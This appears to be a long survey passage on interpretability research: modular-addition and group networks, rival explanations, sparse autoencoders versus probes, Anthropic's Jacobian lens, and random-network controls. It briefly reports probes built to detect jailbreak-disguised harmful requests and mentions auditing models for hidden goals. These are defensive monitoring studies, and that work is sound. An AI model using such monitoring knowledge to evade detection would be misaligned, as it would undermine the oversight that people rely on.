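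Zhong and colleagues also trained networks with intermediate amounts of attention and found a sharp transition from pizza to clock as attention increased. Some networks apparently used both algorithms. In wider networks, the transition came at a higher level of attention. By a strict criterion, only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task placed the numbers on circles. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, and the team left the algorithms of those networks for future study. A correct description of one trained network may therefore not apply to another that gives the same answers.

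Later work looked for something the variants share. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that they all carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several smaller numbers. Roughly, each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every set. On this view, clock and pizza are two ways to carry out one step of the same algorithm. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies why training produces Fourier features in two-layer networks. It proposes a lottery ticket mechanism, in which some features happen to start with an advantage in the random initial weights and win out during training.

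### Shuffling five objects

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set of operations that one can combine and undo. Another is S₅, the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to predict the result of combining two elements of a group, and generalised the clock to explain how the networks do it.

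They began with a theory of the algorithm the network would use. According to their acknowledgements, a conversation at a party sparked the project, and one participant contributed the algorithm's core idea. The algorithm uses representations, which assign a matrix ρ(a) to each group element a so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining elements. The network would look up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiply them to get ρ(ab), and score each answer c by the trace of ρ(abc⁻¹), the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace is largest when c = ab. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the clock is a special case.

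The evidence looked thorough. In the main network for S₅, the embeddings used only 17 of 120 possible dimensions, exactly those belonging to the sign and standard representations. The traces for these two representations explained 85% of the variation in the scores. The team could extract the matrices ρ(ab) from the neurons' activations almost perfectly. For the standard representation, deleting the ρ(ab) part of the activations raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, while deleting the ρ(a) and ρ(b) parts changed nothing. However, in the neurons for that representation, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11% of the variation, and another 12% was not explained by ρ(a), ρ(b) or ρ(ab). The team suggested that this unexplained part was a side effect of multiplying matrices with such simple neurons.

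Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same set-up and reached a different conclusion. They also noticed early on that the networks concentrated on particular representations, but continued investigating. When they plotted one neuron's inputs, before the step that removes negative values, they found only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets of a subgroup.

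A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one, such as the 24 rearrangements of five objects that leave the object in place 5 where it is. The cosets of this subgroup divide the 120 rearrangements in S₅ into five sets of 24, according to where the object in place 5 ends up. S₅ has only 156 subgroups, so Stander and colleagues could check every neuron against all of them. In the 228 networks they trained on S₅ and the larger group S₆, more than 99% of the neurons varied less within the cosets of some subgroup than overall, and most of these hardly varied within them.

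A neuron can use this to check, for instance, whether two rearrangements together move the object in place 5 to place 1. The first rearrangement moves that object to some place, and the second moves the object in some place to place 1. The answer is yes if the two places are the same. The neuron receives one number for each rearrangement:

| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number if the first moves the object there | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
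| Number if the second takes an object from there | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers add to zero only when the places match. The neuron replaces negative sums with zero, so it misses half of the mismatches, which a second neuron with all the signs reversed detects. With 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and finishing places, the network can identify any of the 120 results without multiplying a matrix.

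Stander and colleagues tested some unusual predictions of this account. Reversing the signs of both inputs should do no harm, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Reversing only one should prevent the cancellation, and accuracy fell to 0%. Letting the neurons keep the size of negative sums, instead of replacing them with zero, should make each neuron a better detector, and the loss fell when they made this change. They say that the representation account does not predict this.

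They also reinterpreted the earlier evidence. A function that is constant on cosets will concentrate on certain representations, and a network that counts how many cosets two elements share will produce scores that correlate with the traces. Under either account, deleting the relevant part of the activations harms the network's performance. They could not find the matrix multiplication that Chughtai and colleagues had described, except in the case of the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers.

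### A structure both teams missed

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied the same kind of network and found a structure that connects the two accounts. For the standard representation of S₅, this structure is a set of five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. The representation's matrices shuffle these vectors just as the rearrangements shuffle five objects. A neuron's input from a rearrangement depends only on which of the five vectors the matrix moves to a particular position, so the input takes at most five values, and all 24 rearrangements in a coset give the same value. The network therefore contains the representations that Chughtai and colleagues found, and these produce the cosets that Stander and colleagues found.

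Wu and colleagues also proposed a stricter way to compare explanations. They turn each explanation into a program that takes the network's weights as input and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs of rearrangements gives its exact accuracy without any understanding of how it works, but understanding it should make it possible to prove a good guarantee with less computation. If the explanation is wrong, the guarantee still holds but is weak. Causal scrubbing also scores a whole hypothesis, but it relies on sampled swaps and doesn't guarantee anything about inputs outside the sample.

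On S₅, the new explanation yielded a guarantee of at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks, three times faster than trying every pair. Wu and colleagues could not get any useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone. This favours the new explanation, but less strongly than it appears, because Wu and colleagues proposed it themselves, and someone else might succeed in building proofs from the earlier ones. More than half of the networks also lack a 95% guarantee, either because the explanation is incomplete for them or because the proof is too loose.

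Chughtai and colleagues started with an elegant hypothesis and found what it predicted in the network, whereas Stander and colleagues found the cosets by looking at the neurons and only then designed experiments. But exploration alone was not enough to decide between the two descriptions either, since both teams saw the same concentration on representations, and Stander and colleagues write that they became confident only after the causal experiments.

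### How many explanations pass

These disputes arose because someone happened to propose a second explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many explanations would meet the accepted criteria if researchers could check them all. They call an explanation identifiable if it is the only one that does. The term comes from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of values for its parameters.

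They needed a tiny network to count explanations exhaustively, so they trained one with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They then followed the field's two main strategies.

The first strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it. The team tested every possible circuit by removing the rest of the network, and 85 of them still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that matched its activations. The 85 circuits allowed 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

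The second strategy starts with an algorithm and looks for it in the network. The team tested two algorithms. One computes "A or B" and "not both", then checks that both are true. The other computes "A but not B" and "B but not A", then checks that at least one is true. A match between an algorithm and the network passes if swapping the activations matched to a variable always has the effect the algorithm predicts. Both algorithms had matches that passed, 159 in total.

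As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match with the second strategy, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

The totals exaggerate the problem somewhat, since two circuits that differ by a single connection count as two. XOR is also a very easy task, with only four input combinations (apart from some added noise), so many circuits can get every case right. When the team trained a network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates, so a harder task might leave fewer explanations. But when the team trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, they found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They don't claim that the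 same holds for large language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear there should show why.

### What a passed test leaves open

The consequence for a confirmed hypothesis follows from Bayes' rule. If H₁ and H₂ are rival explanations and E is the result of a test, then

P(H₁ | E) / P(H₂ | E) = [P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)] × [P(H₁) / P(H₂)].

When both explanations predict E, the first ratio on the right is 1, and the test doesn't change their relative odds. Deleting the key frequencies provided evidence against the idea that they didn't matter, but not against the pizza algorithm. A researcher who has only one hypothesis can't tell which rivals her test has excluded, and repeating the same kind of test won't help. She needs one of Platt's crucial experiments, such as Zhong and colleagues' comparison of the effects of a and b. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't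 solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues found that sparsity could not identify a single explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different account.

They also consider the reply that researchers may not need a unique explanation. Physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulation of classical mechanics, which describe different underlying quantities but predict the same experimental results. If an explanation of a network lets researchers predict and control its behaviour, they may not mind that other explanations do too. For example, researchers used the Fourier description to see the new algorithm forming before grokking, and they could have done so without knowing whether the network used the clock or the pizza algorithm.

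The reply works less well when the explanations make different predictions. Someone who mistook a pizza network for a clock would expect it to be equally reliable for every pair of numbers, when it is less reliable for pairs on opposite sides of a circle. For S₅, Wu and colleagues found the five vectors because they tried to explain why representations and cosets both seemed to fit, though it would have been reasonable to treat them as two equally good descriptions.

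## Sparse autoencoders and targeted probes compared

Stander and colleagues could check every neuron against all 156 subgroups of S₅ because mathematicians already had a complete list of them. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a language model might represent. A researcher can train a sparse autoencoder to produce such a list from the model's activations, or choose a single concept and train a probe for it. In 2025 several teams compared the two methods on the same tasks, and the probes usually did better. But the researchers had chosen nearly all the concepts in advance, and they disagree about how much they can learn from such tests about a tool for finding new concepts.

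### From activations to a dictionary

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input from an intermediate representation. Let x be the activations of one layer of a language model at one word. An encoder turns x into a list z of feature values, and a decoder turns z into a reconstruction x̂:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction in the space of activations, so apart from the constant b_dec, the reconstruction is a sum of directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. The list z is usually much longer than x, which would let the network copy its input and learn nothing. The training loss therefore has two terms:

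L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty that pushes most entries of z to zero. Ideally, the penalty would count the nonzero entries, and *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) first states the problem this way. But a count has no useful gradient, so researchers sum the values instead. They also have to fix the length of each direction, since the network could otherwise reduce the penalty by shrinking z and lengthening the directions. In a common alternative, the encoder keeps only the K largest values and sets the rest to zero, so no penalty is needed.

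In an invented example, a layer has two activations and a dictionary of three features, with λ = 1 and b_dec = 0. The encoder's weights for each feature equal that feature's direction, and every encoder bias is −0.5. At the end of "The keys to the cabinet", x = (3, 1).

| Feature | Direction | Encoder's sum | Value in z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject | (1, 0) | 3 − 0.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Furniture | (0, 1) | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 0.5 |
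| Computer code | (−0.6, 0.8) | −1.8 + 0.8 − 0.5 = −1.5 | 0 |

The reconstruction is (2.5, 0.5). Its squared error is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, the penalty is 2.5 + 0.5 = 3, and the loss is 3.5. Values of 3 and 1 would reconstruct x exactly, but the penalty would bring the loss to 4. Minimizing the loss therefore means allowing some error to keep the values smaller. If the second activation were 0.4 instead of 1, the furniture feature would be off.

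The idea behind sparse autoencoders dates to at least the 1990s, when Olshausen and Field learned a sparse code for natural images and got features that resembled the receptive fields of neurons in the visual cortex. By 2023, probes had shown that a language model's activations contain information such as each word's part of speech, but researchers could not list everything the activations contain by reading single neurons, because these mix unrelated features. Two groups applied sparse autoencoders to language models at about the same time that year, one led by Hoagy Cunningham and the other, at Anthropic, by Trenton Bricken.

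The autoencoders' features were easier to interpret. In a small one-layer model, some had meanings as narrow as "Arabic text" or "citations in scientific papers". In 2024 Anthropic reported results from a much larger model, including a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. When the company raised that feature's value, its chatbot mentioned the bridge in most answers. Nobody had to label text about bridges to find the feature, so the tool seemed promising to people who didn't know in advance what a model might represent.

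Researchers usually name a feature by giving another language model some texts that strongly activate the feature and some that don't, then asking what the first group has in common. They can check the answer by having a model label new texts for that concept and comparing the labels with the feature's activations.

### Tests on concepts chosen in advance

The loss measures how well a dictionary reconstructs activations, but not whether its features are the ones the model uses. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argued that good features should help with some practical task, and chose probing as the test. They collected 113 datasets, each with a yes/no question about a text, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether a place is in Manhattan, or whether a named athlete plays basketball.

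For the ordinary probes, they ran the texts through Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, and trained five kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to small neural networks, on the activations at the last token. For the autoencoder probes, they replaced the activations with feature values from existing dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 or a million features. They kept the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the "yes" and "no" examples, and trained a logistic regression on those. They scored each probe by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" example above a random "no" example.

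With more than a hundred datasets, autoencoder probes were bound to win on some by luck. The team therefore tested whether adding them to a set of other methods improves average results on new data when the method for each task is chosen by its performance on validation data. With up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose autoencoder probes for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without them. Adding an option can lower the average because a method sometimes does best on the validation data by chance.

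The team had not expected autoencoders to help much with plentiful, balanced data, so it also made the tasks harder:

- It cut the training data to as few as two examples.
- It varied the share of "yes" examples from 5% to 95%.
- It flipped up to half of the training labels.
- It tested probes on texts unlike those in training, for instance in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

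The autoencoder probes gave no advantage on average under any of these conditions. In the last two, the validation data did not resemble the test data, so the team compared one autoencoder probe directly with logistic regression, and logistic regression did better. The core results also held for a second model, Llama-3.1-8B.

An earlier post by Kantamneni and Engels was more hopeful. In its original title, they asked what autoencoder probes were good for and answered "Absolutely something!" They later added a correction saying that ordinary logistic regression had worked just as well in the case studies that had excited them most. Autoencoder probes had also seemed better at combining evidence from several tokens, but adding an attention mechanism to the ordinary probe removed most of that advantage. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they add that reconstruction loss may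 be a poor guide to performance on the tasks people care about.

A second benchmark, AxBench (Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers 500 concepts, with synthetic texts that do or don't contain each one. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) summarises its results. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, four other methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model whether the concept was present, detected the concepts better than the autoencoder did. AxBench also tests steering, which means making a model bring a given concept into its answers. A language model judged whether each answer was fluent, responded to the user's request and included the concept. Raising the value of the best-matching autoencoder feature did worse than either fine-tuning the model or telling it in the prompt to include the concept.

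In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team described using probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. The team had expected a probe built from a few interpretable autoencoder features to be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training data. But when tested on jailbreaks that had not appeared in training, ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect and the autoencoder probes did worse. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

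### Why labels help

An ordinary probe can use any direction in activation space, and training moves it towards the one that best separates the "yes" examples from the "no" examples. The autoencoder's directions were fixed before the basketball question was posed, by training it to reconstruct activations on general text. If a concept accounts for little of the variation in the activations, the autoencoder can leave it out with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Peng and colleagues point out that the feature values also contain strictly less information about a text than the original activations. In the invented example, the encoder turns an activation of 0.4 along the furniture direction into zero, while a probe on the original activations could still read it.

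This explains the results with plentiful data better than the results with scarce data. With ten examples and thousands of activations, many directions separate the examples perfectly, and most of them will fail on new texts. If the dictionary had a feature that meant exactly "basketball player", a few examples should be enough to pick it out, because only a small fraction of the features are active on any one text. A good dictionary could therefore make up for the lost information by narrowing the search. The dictionaries tested didn't, even with very few examples, which suggests that many of their features matched the tested concepts poorly.

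Features that correlate with the label only by accident account for part of the failure, at least on some tasks. In a follow-up experiment on whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight features that differed most between the two classes and had a language model rank their descriptions by relevance. "Mentions of living rooms" came first, and "objects and materials related to scientific experiments" came last. On texts unlike the training data, a probe that used only the top feature had an AUC 0.024 higher than one that used all eight. A similar reduction raised the AUC by 0.052 on a task about whether a text answers a question, but pruning did not help in the same way on a third task.

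Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that recent tests may undervalue autoencoders because they mostly use well-defined tasks with clean labels and similar training and test data. This is a fair objection to AxBench, which uses synthetic texts, but it applies less to the experiments by Kantamneni and colleagues, who deliberately corrupted the labels, or to DeepMind's tests on unfamiliar jailbreaks.

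### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues accept the negative results but think the experiments tested the wrong kind of task. In detection and steering, the researcher chooses the concept in advance, such as mentions of dogs in a text or sycophancy in a model's answers. Peng and colleagues call this acting on known concepts. In other tasks the researcher has to find the concept, for example when she asks what makes people click on a headline. They call this discovering unknown concepts, though the concept itself may be familiar. She may know what surprise is without knowing that it predicts clicks. Peng and colleagues argue that autoencoders are especially good at discovery because an autoencoder lists thousands of candidate concepts to choose from.

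Their main example is HypotheSAEs, a 2025 method for finding hypotheses in large collections of text. Suppose a researcher has thousands of headlines and the number of clicks each received. The method has three steps:

- Train a sparse autoencoder on embeddings of the headlines, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
- Select the features that best predict clicks.
- Have a language model describe each selected feature, which turns it into a hypothesis such as "headlines about protests get more clicks".

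In its developers' tests, HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, counts of short phrases, a language model prompted to suggest hypotheses, and the same pipeline without the autoencoder, which selects directly from the embeddings. Human raters also found its hypotheses more helpful. This is good evidence because the baselines include the obvious simpler methods, but the five people who developed HypotheSAEs also wrote the position paper, so independent comparisons would be more convincing.

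An imperfect feature does less damage when a researcher uses it to find a hypothesis than when she uses it as a detector. Suppose the protest feature is active on only 70% of headlines about protests. A detector built on it would miss the other 30%. But a researcher who only wants the hypothesis can read "protests" off the feature, have people or a language model mark every headline for protests, and test whether those marks are linked to clicks, without using the autoencoder again. She should run this test on headlines that weren't used to select the feature.

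Researchers have used the same approach to find differences between models, by running an autoencoder on the outputs of two models and looking for features that are more common in one. One study found that the larger of two OLMo2 models was better at using archaic spellings in historical texts, such as "wood" for "would". Another looked for features that predict which of two answers people prefer in the data used to train chatbots. The raters often preferred toxic answers and tended to reject answers that emphasised environmental sustainability. Peng and colleagues cite no comparison with simpler methods for either study. The studies show that autoencoders can find such patterns, but not that they are the best way to find them.

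Researchers can also discover how a model computes its output. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it", and the model rhymed it with "rabbit". Using a close relative of the sparse autoencoder, they found that features for "words rhyming with 'it'" and for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. This suggested that the model was planning the rhyme before writing the second line, and intervening on the features confirmed it. For the sum 36 + 59, the team found a combination few people would have guessed beforehand: one feature for a result ending in 5 and another for adding roughly 40 to roughly 50, which together give 95.

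The division between known and unknown concepts is useful, but it doesn't fit all the evidence. Kantamneni and colleagues also used autoencoders to look for wrong labels and accidental patterns in their datasets. These are discovery tasks, since nobody knew beforehand what the flaws would be, but simple methods without autoencoders achieved similar results. Conversely, Peng and colleagues cite recent work in which autoencoders do well on known concepts, including a paper in which more careful feature selection produced good steering. They also acknowledge that someone could accept their distinction and still think the most important problems involve known concepts, such as harmful intent.

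### Assumptions built into the dictionary

A sparse autoencoder doesn't need a list of concepts, but it assumes that features are directions, that a feature's strength is a distance along its direction, that features combine by addition, and that only a few are active at once. The researcher also chooses how many features the dictionary has and roughly how many are active. Training still produces a dictionary when the network doesn't fit these assumptions, and even when the network's weights are random.

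One consequence is feature splitting. A small dictionary may have one feature for plural nouns, while a larger one has separate features for plural animals, plural tools and plural professions. The narrower features reconstruct the activations more accurately because each can include what is specific to its group. A researcher who sees only the larger dictionary may not notice that the model treats all plurals alike. Neither dictionary shows which level of detail the model uses.

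Absorption is harder to notice. Suppose a model represents "begins with A" as the direction (1, 0) and "is the word *apple*" as (0, 1), so that its activations for "apple" are (1, 1). A faithful dictionary would reconstruct them with both features at a value of 1, for a penalty of 2λ. But the autoencoder can lower the penalty by pointing the apple feature along the diagonal between the two directions. That feature alone, at a value of √2, gives the same reconstruction for a penalty of 1.41λ. The "begins with A" feature then stays off for "apple", although it works for other words. A researcher who looks only at the words that activate this feature will see a clean feature for the letter A and miss the exceptions.

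*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites several papers on the weaknesses of learned dictionaries. In one of them, *A Is for Absorption*, Chanin and colleagues studied splitting and absorption. Another, *Sparse but Wrong*, finds that setting the wrong number of active features makes the learned features incorrect. Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn features at several levels of detail, are one attempt at a remedy. Other researchers have tested them on board games.

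Some representations are curved. The network that adds modulo 113 places its numbers on circles, and no single direction can represent a position on a circle. An autoencoder could still reconstruct one of these circles perfectly by learning 113 features, one for each number, with only one active at a time. This dictionary would be ideal by the measures used in training, but a researcher would have to compare the features' directions to discover the circle, which explains how the network adds.

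The features a sparse autoencoder learns also depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose found in 2025 that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data, but from different random starting weights, learn different features. Norman-Haignere and colleagues had faced a similar risk in their study of auditory cortex, but their components were stable. A sparse dictionary is unique under certain mathematical conditions, but these require the data to be sparse combinations of a fixed set of directions, which is the assumption in question for language models. Until researchers have more stable methods (Fel and colleagues have proposed one for vision models), a feature that recurs in several dictionaries is better evidence than a feature found in only one.

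These faults are tolerable for someone who wants a hypothesis to test, but they matter much more to someone who wants a complete inventory of what a model represents, for instance to say that it contains no hidden goal.

### A dictionary of words

In July 2026 Anthropic published a study that gets its dictionary from the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for directions that make a model more likely to say a particular word, either immediately or later. Their instrument, the Jacobian lens, uses the matrix

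J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

Here h_ℓ,t is the activations at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the activations at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in h_ℓ,t changes h_final,t′. The team averaged it over positions and 1,000 prompts, because on a single prompt a direction may make a token more likely only because of something peculiar to that text. Multiplying J_ℓ by the matrix the model uses to turn its final activations into token scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary.

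The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model the team mainly studied, when the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the team replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a similar unstated step, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time.

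The lens doesn't need the labels a probe requires or the dictionary training an autoencoder requires, and its directions come with names, unlike an autoencoder's. But it shares some of the autoencoder's assumptions. The team describes the contents of a layer as a sum of at most about 25 of these directions, with positive weights, and calls the activations that have this form the J-space. The J-space part accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the activations. Only a small fraction of autoencoder features aligned with the J-space, and the rest were mostly syntactic or bookkeeping features. The lens also can't name a concept that has no single token. "Prompt injection" shows up as "prompt" and "injection", and a researcher is unlikely to find "the grammatical number of the first noun".

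Global workspace theory came before the experiments in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. According to the theory, the brain consists of many specialised processors that work unconsciously and largely in isolation, and information becomes conscious when it enters a small shared workspace that all of them can read. People can usually report such information in words, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives this ability as the starting point of the research. Anthropic writes in its introduction to *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the neuronal version of the theory "inspired much of our work". Gurnee and colleagues say that they designed their experiments to test the theory's functional predictions.

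The researchers took a criterion, reportability, from the theory and built the lens to satisfy it. The theory also predicted that the model can call up these representations on request, reasons with them, uses the same one for many purposes, and does without them in routine tasks. The researchers had not built these properties in, so any of the predictions could have failed. To test the prediction about reasoning, they made a separate representation of each unstated step by averaging activations over prompts that imply it. They then split each representation into a part inside the J-space and a part outside it. Swapping the inside part changed the answer as intended in 61% of 90 cases. Swapping the outside part did so in 28%, although it contained most of the variation, and in only 6% when the J-space was also held fixed.

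To test the prediction about routine tasks, the team showed the model passages in Spanish and swapped its internal representation of "Spanish" for that of "French". The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A probe would have identified the language in every case, so it would not have revealed this difference.

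The team also explored within this design. In one experiment, they told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations. When led to say that it had detected one, the model was most likely to name an elephant. The team noticed that "elephant" was already prominent in the lens while the model was reading the question, and guessed that this was the source of its answer. They then injected other concepts at the same stage, and the model reported the injected concept in most trials.

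A further prediction came from Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two of the neuroscientists who developed the neuronal version of the theory. In the first draft of *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, they objected that the study had not demonstrated ignition, the sudden, all-or-none entry of information into the workspace. They proposed presenting a stimulus at graded strengths. Gurnee and colleagues later added a version of this test, blending the representations of two country names in different proportions. In the early layers the activations followed the blend smoothly, but from a little over a third of the way through the model they switched sharply from one country to the other. Dehaene and Naccache welcomed the result but think it is still unclear whether the model's capacity limits resemble those of people.

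These successes give more support to the claim that the lens picks out something important than to the comparison with the brain. The team averaged over many contexts to select directions that affect what the model says in many situations, so we should expect later parts of the network to use them widely. Gurnee and colleagues also concede that they drew the boundary between the workspace and the final, output-driven layers partly after looking at the data. *Anthropic's Global Workvibes Theory*, from the newsletter axrlab, relays Erik Hoel's criticism that Anthropic's own code shows no clear division into input, workspace and output layers when applied to open models. Neel Nanda had more success when he tried to replicate some of the findings on an open model at Anthropic's invitation. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* takes no firm position on the theory, but expects that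 auditors could come to use the lens much as they use sparse autoencoders, which are harder to make.

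## Structure found where there is none: the dead salmon and random networks

Training a sparse autoencoder always produces a dictionary, and a language model can write a plausible label for almost any feature in it. Before trusting the labels, a researcher needs to know what the same procedure would produce on a system with no structure to find. Neuroscientists ran the best-known test of this kind on a dead salmon.

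### A salmon in the scanner

In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon* (2009), Bennett, Baird and colleagues put a dead salmon into an MRI scanner. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest in each of 8,064 voxels. Sixteen voxels passed a threshold of p < 0.001, and several of them formed a cluster inside the brain cavity. When the team corrected for the number of comparisons with either of two methods, no voxel passed, even at a relaxed threshold of 0.25.

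About eight of the 8,064 voxels should pass that threshold by chance. The team also ignored groups of fewer than three adjacent voxels, a rule that many researchers used in place of a correction. This rule gives little protection, because neighbouring voxels share much of their noise, so false positives clump together. In the full paper, Bennett and colleagues cite simulations in which a threshold of p < 0.005 and a minimum of ten voxels still produced clusters in pure noise almost every time.

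Researchers already had the corrections in their software, but many didn't use them. Bennett and colleagues counted 260 brain-imaging studies of the relevant kind in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008, and 74% of them had used a correction. At one conference poster session, 9 of 42 posters had. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize, and the Scientific American blog post *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience* credits it with changing how people think about correction.

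Correcting for multiple comparisons protects researchers against mistaking noise for a real effect, and the salmon data contained only noise. The activations of a neural network with random weights, however, depend on its input, so a probe can find real correlations in them that will recur on new data, even though the network has learned nothing.

### Probes on networks that have learned nothing

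*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which a standard method gave a plausible explanation of a randomly initialised network. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly matter to a classifier, can look just as sensible after someone randomises the weights. Probes and sparse autoencoders also find apparent structure in random networks. So do some causal methods, including circuit searches and attempts to match a network to an algorithm by swapping activations.

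The paper's simplest demonstration uses a BERT model with random weights and 300 film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlate with whether a review is positive, and a probe predicts this better than chance. The correlations are weak and probably wouldn't survive a correction for multiple comparisons. The probe's success is harder to dismiss, because random layers scramble the words of a review without erasing them. A review that contains "awful" still produces different activations from one that contains "wonderful", and the probe can learn the difference from the labels.

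The paper therefore recommends comparing a trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. The researcher computes a score T for the trained network, such as a probe's accuracy, then repeats the whole analysis on B randomised networks. Her p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least T) / (B + 1).

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three tests of this kind:

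- Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but at no layer could the test distinguish them from probes on random networks.
- Probes for parts of speech beat the random networks only in the middle layers.
- Probes for the latitude and longitude of places beat the random version of a small Pythia model clearly only by the last layers.

In the third test, the random networks kept the trained model's embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and passing them through random layers lowered this to about 38%. The embeddings therefore contained much of the location information before any later layer processed them. Trained models may still contain the information that probes read from them. For example, a probe on an early layer of BERT may read parts of speech quite accurately, but this doesn't show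 that the layer worked them out.

The same control gives a clear result when a network computes something that is hard to read from its input, as with the nonlinear probes on Othello-GPT.

### Treating an explanation as an estimate

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, and comparison with random networks is one part of this. The researcher would first state which behaviour she is explaining and on what inputs, which questions the explanation should answer, what forms it may take, and how she will measure its errors. She would then report the remaining error and how much the explanation varies with the random seed, the data and her choices of method. Finally, she would test it against stated alternatives, such as a fully random network, a network with a single block of layers randomised, shuffled labels, or a checkpoint from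 early in training. She has to say which she used, because each rules out something different.

Comparing a result against random networks takes a modest amount of computation, since twenty networks are enough for a p-value below 0.05. Some of the alternatives take no more computation than running the model once.

Even so, an explanation can do better than every random network and still not be the only one that fits. Suppose a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher knocks out B, the network still works, so she may report A as the circuit. Someone who knocks out A first may report B. The two circuits are equally accurate and equally small, so preferring the simpler one doesn't help. To find out that both components matter, she has to set A to 1 when X is 0. The output changes to 1, but it would stay at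 0 if B alone were the circuit. Until she runs this test, she should report that either component is enough.

The paper exempts exploratory work because such work is meant to generate hypotheses. The exemption is reasonable for someone browsing a dictionary of features. But a published label such as "this feature represents deception" is a claim, even if an automated pipeline wrote it, so the exemption probably shouldn't cover it.

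### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran the control on those automated pipelines in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of the models. The first version had the weights from before training. The second had new random weights with the same mean and variance as each trained weight matrix. The third also had new random weights but kept the trained embeddings.

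They also needed a case in which the score should be no better than chance, so they replaced each word's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise every time the word occurred. This left no word with a consistent representation.

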